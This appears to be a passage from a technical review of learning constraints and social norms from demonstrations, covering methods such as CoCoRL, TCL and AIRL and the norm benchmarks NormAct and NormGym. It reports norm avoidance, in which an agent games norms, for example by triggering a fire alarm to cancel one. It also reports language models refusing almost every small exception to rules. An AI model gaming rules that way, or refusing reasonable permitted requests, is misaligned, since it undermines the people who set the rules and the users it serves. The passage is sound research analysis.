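How much reward CoCoRL loses depends on the variety of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in the features, that each demonstrator is optimal, and that new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' own. Every linear reward has a best safe policy at some corner of the true feasible set. Once a demonstrator has shown that corner, the regret for that reward is zero. If $P(v)$ is the probability that a random reward leads to corner $v$, the chance of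 any regret after $k$ demonstrations is at most

$$\sum_v P(v)\,\big(1-P(v)\big)^k ,$$

which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the average regret disappears for demonstrators who make mistakes but favour better policies.

For a courier whose deliveries favour the corridor half the time and the bay half the time, the chance of regret after $k$ demonstrations is $1/2^k$. Four demonstrations bring it below 10%. The general bound, which holds for any distribution, requires 59, or about 14 million for a feasible set with 100,000 corners. The bound therefore shows that the method converges, but it is little help in planning an experiment.

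Rare tasks are a weakness here too. If only 5% of deliveries favour the bay, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten demonstrations uses it. The overall chance of regret is only about 3%, but a courier that has never seen the bay used loses reward on every delivery where the bay is best.

### The gridworlds and the road junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids with 20 goals, 10 restricted cells and four constraints. They generated 100 random versions and solved each one exactly by linear programming, so training failures could not affect the results. Its policies were safe under the original range of rewards, new goals and new dynamics, and their return approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew.

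Three baselines used inverse reinforcement learning and added what they had learned to the new reward:

- *Average IRL* inferred a reward from each demonstration and took the average, in the hope that the individual goals would cancel out.
- *Shared Reward IRL* inferred a separate reward for each demonstrator together with one penalty common to all.
- *Known Reward IRL* received the demonstrators' true rewards and learned only the common penalty.

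None of them was reliably safe, even on the original range of rewards. Known Reward IRL failed although it had information that CoCoRL lacked.

The driving experiment used a simulated four-way junction. The constraints allowed a car to speed in up to 20% of steps, drive too close to another car in up to 20%, leave the road in up to 10%, and collide in up to 5%. The simulated demonstrators varied in their preferred speed and heading. In the test with a new task, the demonstrators all turned left or right, and the new reward was for going straight.

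With around 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL drove straight across safely and earned a high return. With fewer demonstrations, the stationary fallback controller often took over. The violation rate was low in both cases, so the researchers also reported how often they used the fallback. Whenever the search found a policy inside the hull, that policy satisfied the true constraints.

The policies from inverse reinforcement learning earned decent returns and usually avoided crashes, which would also have reduced their reward. They ignored the speed limit and the safe distance, both of which conflicted with the reward. These results come from five runs per condition, compared with 100 in the grids.

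### A pass that did not need a constraint

The replay baseline, which stored the demonstrators' policies and learned no constraint, was bound to match CoCoRL in the gridworld test with new goals, as it did. If the reward is linear in the features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)$, then every policy in the hull, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, satisfies

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\theta\cdot f(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i\,\theta\cdot f(\pi_i).$$

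The grid experiments used occupancy measures as features, which makes every reward linear. A mixture of demonstrations therefore can't earn more than the best demonstration in it, so one of the hull's corners is always optimal, and every corner is a stored demonstration. No choice of new goals could have distinguished the two methods. Passing the test shows that the demonstrations were safe and varied enough for the new goals, but it is not evidence that the agent needed a learned constraint to do well.

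When Lindner and colleagues replaced the defensive drivers in the junction with aggressive ones, the stored policies became unsafe, while CoCoRL remained safe. A stored policy leads to different states under the new dynamics, so the evidence that it was safe before no longer applies. CoCoRL's inequalities limit the feature expectations, so any policy that satisfies them under the new dynamics is still safe, provided that the true costs and thresholds are the same.

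The methods also gave different results when the new task was to go straight, because the stored policies could only turn left or right. CoCoRL succeeded partly because the researchers described each situation by nine features but gave the constraint learner only four: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. The other five recorded the car's speed, its heading and which of the three exits it had reached. By leaving these out, the researchers had already treated the direction of travel as part of the task and not the constraint. With all nine features, the hull would have contained no policy that ever goes straight, since the feature for going straight was zero in every demonstration and so in any average of them. Lindner and colleagues note that the method can use all the features if it receives more varied demonstrations.

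## Task goals left inside the learned rule

Lindner and colleagues chose the constraint's features themselves, which kept the car's direction of travel out of the constraint. When a learner has to separate the task from the constraint using demonstrations, part of the old task can end up in the constraint. The learned rule then still rewards progress on the old task, which can lead the agent in the wrong direction on a new one.

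Suppose the courier's learner is not given the training reward. It correctly infers the total, which is the training reward minus 20 for each forbidden route, but attributes only half of the training reward to the task. It keeps the remainder as its rule, so the rule contains the other half of the training reward as well as the penalties.

| Route | Training reward | Learned task reward | Remainder | New reward | New reward plus remainder |
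|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 10 | 5 | −15 | 1 | −14 |
| Corridor | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Bay | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Yard | 2 | 1 | −19 | 8 | −11 |

Under the new reward, the best safe route is the bay, but the courier takes the corridor because the remainder still favours it by 2. The courier breaks no rule, but it earns 1 less than it would have by taking the bay.

The corridor-only rule would lead to the same mistake, but the tester can distinguish the two faults by raising the reward. If the new reward is tripled, the corridor scores 12.5 and the bay 13.5, so the courier switches to the bay. Under the corridor-only rule, it would avoid the bay at any reward. If a penalty is too small, larger rewards make violations more likely. Giving the rule more weight corrects a small penalty but amplifies any leftover task content. At ten times the weight, that content favours the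 corridor by 20.

### Taking the task out of an overall reward

Jang and colleagues designed transferable constraint learning (TCL) to prevent this fault. Their learner receives demonstrations and a family $\mathcal R_p$ of possible task rewards, but not the task reward itself. It learns one overall reward $r$, finds the task reward $r_p$ that explains as much of it as possible, and keeps the remainder $r_c$ as the constraint:

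$$\max_{r_p\in\mathcal R_p,\;r_c}\;\big[J_{\text{IRL}}(r,\pi)-J_{\text{RD}}(r_p,\pi)\big]\quad\text{with } r=r_p+r_c$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that minimises the first term for a given $r$. With $\mathcal D$ for the demonstrations, the two terms are

$$J_{\text{IRL}}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[r]-\mathbb E_\pi[r]-H(\pi),\qquad J_{\text{RD}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

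The first term is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with a bonus $H$ for randomness. The second term compares $\pi$ with $\pi_p$, the policy that the task reward alone would produce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as they become more different.

To use the constraint with a new task reward, Jang and colleagues solve

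$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\big[r_{\text{new}}(s,a)+\lambda\, r_c(s,a)+\lambda\,\xi\big],\qquad \xi=\max_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}-r_c(s,a).$$

The cost is $-r_c$, and the threshold $\xi$ is the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations. The algorithm finds a new multiplier for each new reward, so it avoids the weakness of a fixed penalty.

A new multiplier does not remove leftover task content, though. In the courier example, the threshold is the corridor's cost of −3.5. The bay's cost of −1.5 is over that threshold, so the leftover preference for the corridor becomes a ban on the bay.

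On longer tasks, leftover content can also permit violations. Suppose a learned rule adds 1 to the cost for every metre between the robot and the old goal, and 3 for the forbidden act. If the demonstrator started 5 metres away, the threshold is 5. If that threshold applies at every step, the robot can commit the forbidden act anywhere within 2 metres of the old goal, but it can't go more than 5 metres from it even when it behaves safely.

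Choosing the task reward by how closely its policy matches the overall policy is also unreliable when the constraint strongly affects behaviour. In the courier example, if the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of its reward, as in Jang and colleagues' approximation, the divergence is 16.0 for the true task reward and 9.9 for a tenth of it. The true reward gives the larger divergence because it sends the courier through the ward, which the overall policy almost never does. This criterion would therefore select the smaller reward and leave nine tenths of the task reward in the learned rule. The problem should be milder on tasks with many steps, where the constraint affects the choice in only a few of the states the policy visits.

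### The tray-carrying test

In Jang and colleagues' main simulation, a tray had to carry an object to a goal without the object tilting more than 15 degrees. The learner received 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The researchers then trained policies with the learned constraint and ran them in 6,000 test environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. A run counted as a success if the tray and the object reached the goal without a violation.

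TCL's success rate reached 89.1%, with a reported lead of up to 72% over the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues. The 72% figure is the largest gap in any condition, which occurred with two new objects, not an average over the 6,000 environments. It could mean percentage points or a relative difference. If it means percentage points, the older method succeeded in at most 17% of the runs with two new objects. If it is relative, the older method could have succeeded in about half of them.

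The older method did about as well as TCL or slightly worse when the start and goal positions were like those in the demonstrations. Its success fell sharply with the new objects, and Jang and colleagues conclude that its constraint still contained parts of the task. But a new object changes how the load tips and slides while the task stays the same, so a constraint that fitted only the bar's movements would fail in the same way even if it contained no part of the task. Two other baselines failed because their constraints were too restrictive.

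The task reward also had the same form in every test. It was 1 within 0.01 units of the goal and −0.1 times the distance to the goal otherwise. Because the state includes the goal's position, a learned rule that still rewarded approaching the goal would have rewarded approaching the new one, which would have helped the agent. To detect this, a test would need a new reward that makes approaching the goal a mistake, such as one for carrying the tray away from it.

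The same objection applies to two other simulations, in which an agent followed a wall at a set distance or wiped a surface with enough force. TCL had the lowest violation rate in both, but the reward was again for reaching a goal. TCL also learned from 16 demonstrations of a real robot arm carrying a bar, and the arm then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far.

In *Transferable-Reward Decomposition for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jang and Park tested an earlier version of the method on a somewhat larger change to the task. They trained a simulated arm to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, then moved both the goal and the obstacles. Their method's success rate fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, while the success rate of a baseline combining inverse reinforcement learning with regression fell from 41.3% to 7.8%. Their method transferred much better than the baseline, but it failed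 in about half of its runs even before the change.

### Features chosen by hand

TCL's separation of the constraint from the task depends heavily on the family of possible task rewards. In the tray experiment, Jang and colleagues built these rewards from the positions of the tray and the goal. In the other two experiments, they used only the distance to the goal. A task reward without information about tilt cannot include a rule about tilt, so the researchers had settled much of the separation before learning began.

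If the family of task rewards is too narrow, part of the task is left in the learned constraint. For example, a demonstrator may slow down near the goal to stop accurately, but a task reward based only on position can't represent a preference about speed. A family that is too broad can absorb part of the constraint. A rule against carrying the tray through a certain area also concerns position, so the learner might treat it as part of the task and drop it when the task changes.

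Liu and colleagues also note in their survey that the researchers selected the features manually. When suitable features are lacking, they suggest simple indicators, such as whether the agent has reached the goal. *Masked IRL* (2025) instead uses language to identify which parts of the state matter to a task. This could replace some of the manual selection, but the method learns a single reward for a person's preferences and does not separate out a constraint.

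The survey also describes methods by Liu and Zhu that learn the reward and the constraint together without first fixing a family of task features. These methods also need a restriction to obtain a unique constraint, so Liu and Zhu assume that both functions are linear in their parameters.

### Checking the correlation

Jang and colleagues also checked the separation without training a new policy. They learned constraints from 100 demonstrations of an agent reaching a point in two dimensions, then drew 1,000 samples in each of 100 random environments. They expressed both the learned and true constraints as rewards, so forbidden acts have negative values. The learned constraint should have almost no correlation with the true task reward and a high correlation with the true constraint. TCL's constraint had a correlation close to zero with the task reward, while the baselines' constraints all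 correlated strongly with it. TCL's constraint also correlated more highly with the true constraint than the baselines' did.

This is more direct evidence of leftover task content than the tray test, because changes in the object cannot explain it. But a faulty rule can also have a low correlation with the training reward. The courier's faulty rule in the table above has a correlation of 0.004 with the training reward and 0.99 with the true constraint. Both values look almost perfect, yet the rule sends the courier down the wrong route. The large penalties on the ward and the yard dominate the calculation, so the small difference between the corridor and the bay barely affects it.

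A correct rule can also have a nonzero correlation with the training reward. The courier's true rule has a correlation of −0.16 because the forbidden ward happens to have a high reward. A tester who knows the true constraint can avoid both problems by comparing only the state-action pairs the constraint allows. In the simplest case, a correct rule gives all of these pairs the same value, so any difference that follows the old task reward is leftover task content.

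### Retraining an agent on the same task

A learned rule can fail even before the tester changes the task. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) split the reward into a known part for the task and an unknown "common-sense reward" for how the agent should behave on any task. The common-sense reward is broader than a hard constraint because it can also discourage acts, such as wasting energy, without forbidding them. They asked whether this reward would produce the right behaviour in a new agent trained from scratch.

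The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested two simple common-sense rewards that did not depend on the task. The first was highest when the gripper moved at a speed of 0.8, and the second when the absolute values of the numbers in the action added up to 3.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a policy and a reward together on 60,000 expert trajectories from a single task, reaching past a wall. The policy learned the desired speed. They then added the known task reward to the final learned reward and trained a new agent on the same task with the same target. The new agent completed the task every time but did not learn the desired speed. The same happened with the rule about action size, and on two other tasks. The correlation between the learned and true speed rewards was only 0.18.

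A tester should retrain an agent on the old task under the learned rule before trying a new task. If the rule fails on the old task, its failure on a new one doesn't show that the rule was wrongly separated from the old task's goals.

### Why adversarial training allows this

In adversarial methods such as GAIL, the policy's reward comes from a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. The policy and the discriminator train in turn, and the reward only has to reflect how the current policy differs from the demonstrator. Once the policy stops making a mistake, later updates to the discriminator can erase the part of the reward that corrected it, while the policy keeps the good behaviour. A new agent starts with nearly random behaviour and receives only the final reward, often in states that neither the demonstrator nor the final policy visited.

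GAIL is an extreme case. As the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, its best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a)+\mu_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\mu_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the policy. When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is 1/2 wherever they go. Every step there then earns the same reward, which gives a new agent no guidance. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise states that a discriminator at convergence cannot serve as a reward for training from scratch.

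Glazer and colleagues used a different method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With $\bar r$ for the known task reward and $f$ for the learned part, their discriminator is

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')+\bar r(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')+\bar r(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

When the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, $D$ is again 1/2, so $f+\bar r=\log\pi$. For the best policy with a bonus for randomness, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value $V(s)$. If each action has a certain outcome $s'$ and the true common-sense reward is $r_{\text{cs}}$, this gives

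$$f(s,a,s')=r_{\text{cs}}(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

The last two terms reward moves towards states that were valuable on the old task, so they are leftover task content. In theory, they are harmless over an endless run, because they cancel out except for $-V(s_0)$, the negative of the starting state's value, which is the same for every policy. But if a run stops after $T$ steps, $\gamma^T V(s_T)$ also remains and rewards the agent for finishing in a state that was good for the old task. The terms can also fail to cancel when the network estimates them inaccurately, which is likely in states far from the demonstrations.

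AIRL can split the learned function further, into $g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. The function $h$ is meant to absorb the old task's values, leaving the true reward in $g$. The proof that this works covers deterministic environments and rewards that depend only on the state. Neither of Glazer and colleagues' two rules meets the second condition, because speed depends on two successive positions and action size depends on the action. Their formula does not include this split.

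Research on AIRL often calls a successful result a "disentangled" reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a disentangled reward as a learned reward that leads to the same best policy as the true one under every set of dynamics considered. This definition concerns the whole reward in changed environments, so a reward can meet it without separating a constraint from the task.

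### From one task to several

Glazer and colleagues next learned each common-sense reward from five experts that did the same task with different targets. This reward did work for new agents with new targets on that task. The five experts supplied 50,000 trajectories in total, fewer than the 60,000 from the single expert, so the improvement came from the variety of the demonstrations, not their number.

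The researchers then used the learned reward on other tasks. Each number below is the new agent's speed divided by the target speed. The columns give the task that the reward came from, and the rows give the new agent's task:

| New agent's task | Learned on: reach past wall | Learned on: press button | Learned on: close drawer | Learned on: push back | Learned on: coffee button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
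| Reach past wall | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Press button | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Close drawer | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Push back | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Coffee button | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Agents reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on the training task, but only 20% to 50% on the other tasks. In a later experiment on another task, an agent with no common-sense reward reached 40%, so the learned rule seems to have had little or no useful effect outside the training task. Results were similar for the rule about action size. Agents with that rule reached 90% to 92% on the training task and 43% to 63% on the others, while an agent without it reached 52%.

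All the agents still completed their new tasks despite the leftover content. The reward may have been tied to the old task, or the network may have had no training data for the new states. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the rule still depended on the task, although the correct rule about action size doesn't depend on the state.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained one shared common-sense reward on six tasks with five targets each, and tested it on a task outside this set:

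| Agent on the new task | Speed (target 0.8) | Action size (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Expert with true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |

The agents with the learned rewards completed the new task in about 99% or more of runs. On this task, the correlation with the true reward was 0.81 for action size and 0.88 for speed, up from 0.18 for speed in the first experiment.

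The formula for $f$ suggests that variety helps because each task has its own value function $V$, and one shared function can't match all of them in the states the tasks have in common. Training therefore favours what the experts share. This effect is weaker if the task can be identified from the state, for instance by the position of a drawer, because the network can then store a different leftover for each task. Kim and colleagues also used several tasks to learn a shared constraint, but the main benefit there was removing false bans.

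Knowing the task rewards also mattered. A baseline that learned a whole reward for each task reached a speed of only 0.11 and completed the new task in 67.5% of runs, even though it had received demonstrations on that task. Glazer and colleagues had the task rewards because they used a benchmark. They argue that such rewards are usually simple to design. For example, a camera could check whether a household robot has finished mopping a floor.

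Their test changes the task reward, unlike the tray experiment. However, they add the learned reward to the new task reward with a fixed weight, so a much larger task reward could still outweigh the learned one. The new tasks also involve new objects and movements, so the test does not isolate the effect of changing the reward.

### Later work

*ILCL*, from the same laboratory as TCL, used TCL as a baseline. In new environments, TCL and all but one of the other baselines broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs. This is only weak evidence against TCL's separation of constraint from task, because the constraints concerned the order of events, such as avoiding blue regions until the agent has reached a green one. TCL's constraint depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot express such a rule unless the state records what has already happened.

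Other recent methods learn from more varied demonstrations but recover rewards without a separate constraint. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines data from agents with different rewards in the same environment. The researchers assume that a small number of shared components can describe all the rewards, so one agent's data can fill gaps in another's. Their method had lower regret than the baselines when the environment changed.

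Villin and colleagues choose which environments to collect demonstrations in. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then selects the ones that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward. A similar method could choose tasks that separate a constraint from the goals behind the demonstrations, but they vary the dynamics and keep the expert's reward the same.

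In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang share a discriminator across related tasks and add a function that measures how far the agent has strayed from expert behaviour. They report an average success rate of 81.2% on navigation and manipulation tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the strongest baseline trained on each task separately. Success at a task does not show whether a rule transferred. Glazer and colleagues' agents, for example, completed every task but at the wrong speed.

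## Learned social norms under new goals

Glazer and colleagues taught their agents rules about speed and action size that applied everywhere. Social norms may have exceptions, give way to urgent goals, or apply only in some places. People can also break them, for example by shouting in a library, whereas a wall stops a robot whatever it is trying to do. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes this possibility of violation as a main difference between norms and other constraints. Following the same rule without any violations is therefore not always the right result under a new reward.

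### Silence and a fire

Suppose a library robot brings readers their books. It earns a reward of 5 for calling out the reader's name and 3 for walking over quietly. The demonstrator always walks over quietly. This behavior is consistent with a ban on noise, a penalty of 4 for noise, or a ban on noise except during a fire.

The tester tries two new tasks, one in which the library is on fire and one in which its shop is having a sale. Both tasks give a reward of 100 for announcing the news loudly and 20 for telling readers quietly, one by one.

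| Learned rule | Fire | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on noise | Stays quiet, loses 80 | Stays quiet, correctly |
| Penalty of 4 for noise | Calls out, correctly | Calls out, breaks the norm |
| Ban on noise except in a fire | Calls out, correctly | Stays quiet, correctly |

A tester who counted every noise as a violation would give the ban a perfect score and fail the correct rule. The solution is to write the exception into the true constraint, as with the hospital ward closed to parcels but not to blood samples, so that noise counts as a violation only when there is no fire. Under this scoring, the ban has no violations but a regret of 80 in the fire.

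Both tasks are needed to distinguish the correct rule from the penalty and the ban. Behaviour under the penalty matches the correct rule in the fire, and behaviour under the ban matches it during the sale. Since the reward is the same size in both tasks, comparing them shows whether the robot speaks because of the fire, as under the correct rule, or because of the size of the reward, as under the penalty.

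The ban failed in the fire for a different reason than the penalty failed during the sale. No fire broke out during the demonstrations, so the learner had no evidence of an exception. It may have correctly separated the norm from the task but learned only part of the norm.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Real norms can have several layers of exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of a rule against stopping on the road. Taxis are exempt because passengers have to get in, but a taxi loses the exemption if it is off duty, if there is a parking space nearby, or if it is on a fast road. Testing only whether a taxi may stop would not reveal whether a learner has learned the limits of the exemption. Each condition needs its own test, such as a scenario where a passenger is waiting beside an almost empty car park.

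Alcaraz also describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms much as other agents game their rewards. In some of his test cases, the agent can create the situation that cancels a norm. The library robot could do this by setting off the fire alarm before announcing the sale. If the alarm cancels the norm, the violation rate is zero, so the tester also has to check who triggered the exception.

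The exceptions people make to social norms are hard to list. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a study with 403 participants about cutting in line at places such as a deli or an airport. The scenarios varied how long the person cutting in would delay the others, how badly off that person would be if they had to wait, and whether they wanted the service the line was for. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) reports that an exception for people who want something else, such as a spoon, does not by itself explain the variation in people's judgements.

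### Graded penalties in a new grid

Instead of listing exceptions, a learner can learn how much each violation matters. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022; a different team from Glazer and colleagues) did this on 81-cell grids in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their learner adds penalties for particular cells, colours and moves to a known task reward.

Each straight step had a penalty of 4, reaching the goal had a reward of 10, and each violation had a true penalty of 50. A detour of up to 12 extra straight steps was therefore better than one violation.

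To test transfer, the team learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid. They then made a new grid with a different start, a different goal, and different coloured and forbidden cells, and collected 50 new demonstrations on it. One learner started from the old penalties and another from scratch. Over 50 repetitions, the learner with the old penalties converged faster, earned more reward and matched the new demonstrations more closely.

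This shows that old penalties give a learner a head start, but not that they work without new demonstrations. The new demonstrations could correct any penalty that had transferred badly. Some needed correcting because the forbidden cells had moved, and only the penalties on colours and moves could still be right.

The experiment also did not test the size of the penalties, since the rewards for steps and goals stayed the same. If each step had reduced the reward by 40, avoiding a penalty of 50 would have justified only one extra step. Any fixed penalty has this weakness when the reward changes. A stricter test would freeze the penalties on colours and moves, train an agent on the new grid without demonstrations, and count its violations. Glazier and colleagues reported only reward and similarity to the demonstrations.

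### Rules inferred from watching others

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), the learner infers explicit rules instead of penalties. Agents in the simulated world eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, such as one that says cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps and considers 68 possible norms.

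For each possible norm $\nu$, the newcomer updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)$ is the probability that the others would take the observed actions $a$, given the history $h$ and the state $s$, if $\nu$ were the only norm. A norm against eating an apple becomes more likely when an agent passes up the apple though it could easily have eaten it, and less likely when the agent eats it. Oldenburg and Tan count a norm as learned once its probability reaches 0.95.

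| Share of the episode | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.83 |

By the end, the newcomer had learned roughly four of the five real norms and roughly nine false ones. When the others followed only one norm, it still learned roughly nine false ones.

Many of the false norms described how the world usually worked. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The others had never done so, but only because regular cleaning kept the river below that level. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

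This false norm did not reduce the newcomer's reward during the episode. But if its next job were to clean a river that is already 60% dirty, it would stand still and, like the courier that refused every delivery, have a violation rate of zero but high regret.

Other false norms would cause no regret. A duty to clean the river at 30% dirt already implies a duty to clean it at 40%, so learning both lowers precision without changing what the agent may do. Precision counts this duplicate and the ban on moving as equal mistakes, but testing the norms under a new goal can distinguish them.

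The newcomer also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. If it became the farmer, it might not pay the cleaner. Oldenburg and Tan did not give the newcomer a new goal, so these consequences are predictions.

### Norms that nobody mentions

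In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI planners follow norms that their instructions leave out. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks, in which a planner could reach the goal with or without breaking a norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned every scene with an instruction that did not mention a norm, one that gave a broad reminder, and one that stated the exact rule.

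| Task | Goal reached, no mention | Norm followed, no mention | Norm followed, broad reminder | Norm followed, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning shared objects | 62.7% | 0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Washing used dishes | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Avoiding private rooms | 45.3% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| All 11 tasks | 67.4% | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

The planners could reach the goal without following the norm. They cleaned the floor in most runs but never put the mop back, which a tester who measured only goal success would have missed.

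The opposite problem appeared when the planners had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of runs that followed the norm and also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule stated, the planners followed the norm but failed to reach the goal in half of all runs.

The planners relied on prior knowledge, the scene, and the instruction. They did not learn a constraint from demonstrations and then apply it to a new task, so these results do not show that a learned constraint failed to transfer. A planner that leaves dishes dirty may have prior knowledge of the norm but not apply it.

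*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a transfer test. The researchers invented 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag, so that a language model could not know them beforehand. The model spends 200 steps in a simulated community, where a red cross marks anyone who breaks the norm, and writes down its belief about the norm. The researchers then freeze this belief and give the model new goals and starting positions, in the same layout or a new one. They chose test episodes in which the shortest path always breaks the norm.

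Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes in familiar layouts and 51.3% in new ones, so what it had learned mostly transferred. In familiar layouts, GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0% when it relied on its own belief about the norm and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from what it had learned, not from difficulty in following a known norm. This comparison serves the same purpose as training a second policy with the true constraint.

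In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It dropped this rule only after being penalized for one of its own moves, even though other agents had already broken the rule 173 times without being punished. If it had still applied the rule in the test, it would have avoided safe routes.

Zero violations is the right target in NormGym because its norms apply even when a goal is urgent. The new goals change the agent's destination more than its type of task, so the test provides little evidence about whether the agent would follow the norms under a very different reward.

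### A constraint or a weight

Researchers disagree about what should happen when a norm and a valuable goal conflict. Alcaraz argues that no reward should justify a violation, which rules out penalties because a large enough reward could outweigh them. His agent therefore estimates reward and violations separately. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the most reward.

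In his example, a taxi can earn a reward of 100 by stopping illegally for a passenger, 80 by speeding to a parking space, or 60 by driving there at the speed limit. The agent drives at the speed limit and earns 60. On this view, flexibility should come from the norm's exceptions rather than from the reward.

The opposing view is that a norm can be weighed against other goals. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) start with the question of whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. They combine a policy that pursues only the goal with one that respects the learned norms, and vary the weight on each. But they compare the results with an optimal agent in the constrained grid, not with people, so the experiment does not show what weight people would choose.

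In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people whether they would make exceptions to rules. When a friend had set a $10 limit for flour, 92.3% would pay $10.01. Most (59.6%) would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but only 9.4% would approve one 15 miles outside it. Most (83.3%) would also drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted. Language models such as o1 and Claude Opus 4 refused almost every exception, however small.

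A score that counts every breach would rank those models above the people. The answers suggest that people weigh how serious a breach is, which supports the idea of a weight. They don't show what an agent should do, since the friend may have meant the limit strictly.

The two views require different scores. If the norm is a constraint, the tester measures violations against the norm with all its exceptions, and then the regret compared with the best policy that obeys it. If the norm has a weight $w$, a violation is not automatically a failure. The tester measures how far the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best trade-off:

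$$R_w=\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)-w\,J_c(\pi)\big]-\big[J_r(\hat\pi)-w\,J_c(\hat\pi)\big]$$

During the library sale, a loud announcement earns the robot 80 more reward than a quiet one. If staying quiet has a weight of 50, the robot should make the loud announcement, and choosing the quiet one gives a regret of 30. If the weight is 200, the robot should choose the quiet announcement, and the loud one gives a regret of 120. If staying quiet is a constraint, the loud announcement is a violation at any reward.

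The sale also shows where the views conflict. If the rewards and the weight are the same, the robot has to treat the sale and the fire alike. A defender of weights can answer that the sale should have been worth less than the fire warning. But then whoever writes the new reward must value everything on one scale, while the constraint view requires someone to foresee the exceptions.

Alcaraz also offers a compromise that lets the agent accept slightly more expected violations than the minimum. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and earn rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent chooses the first action, but an agent with a margin of 0.3 above the minimum chooses the second. A tester would then have to allow for that margin before calling a violation a failure.

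Some duties begin only after a violation. For example, a reader who takes a phone call in the library should at least whisper. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) acknowledges that its method, which trains an agent to avoid violations, may not handle such duties, and suggests penalties that depend on how much of the norm set the agent has violated. Measuring the share of episodes with a violation would also miss the difference between a whispered call and a shouted one.

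## Which new rewards to test, and how to read the result

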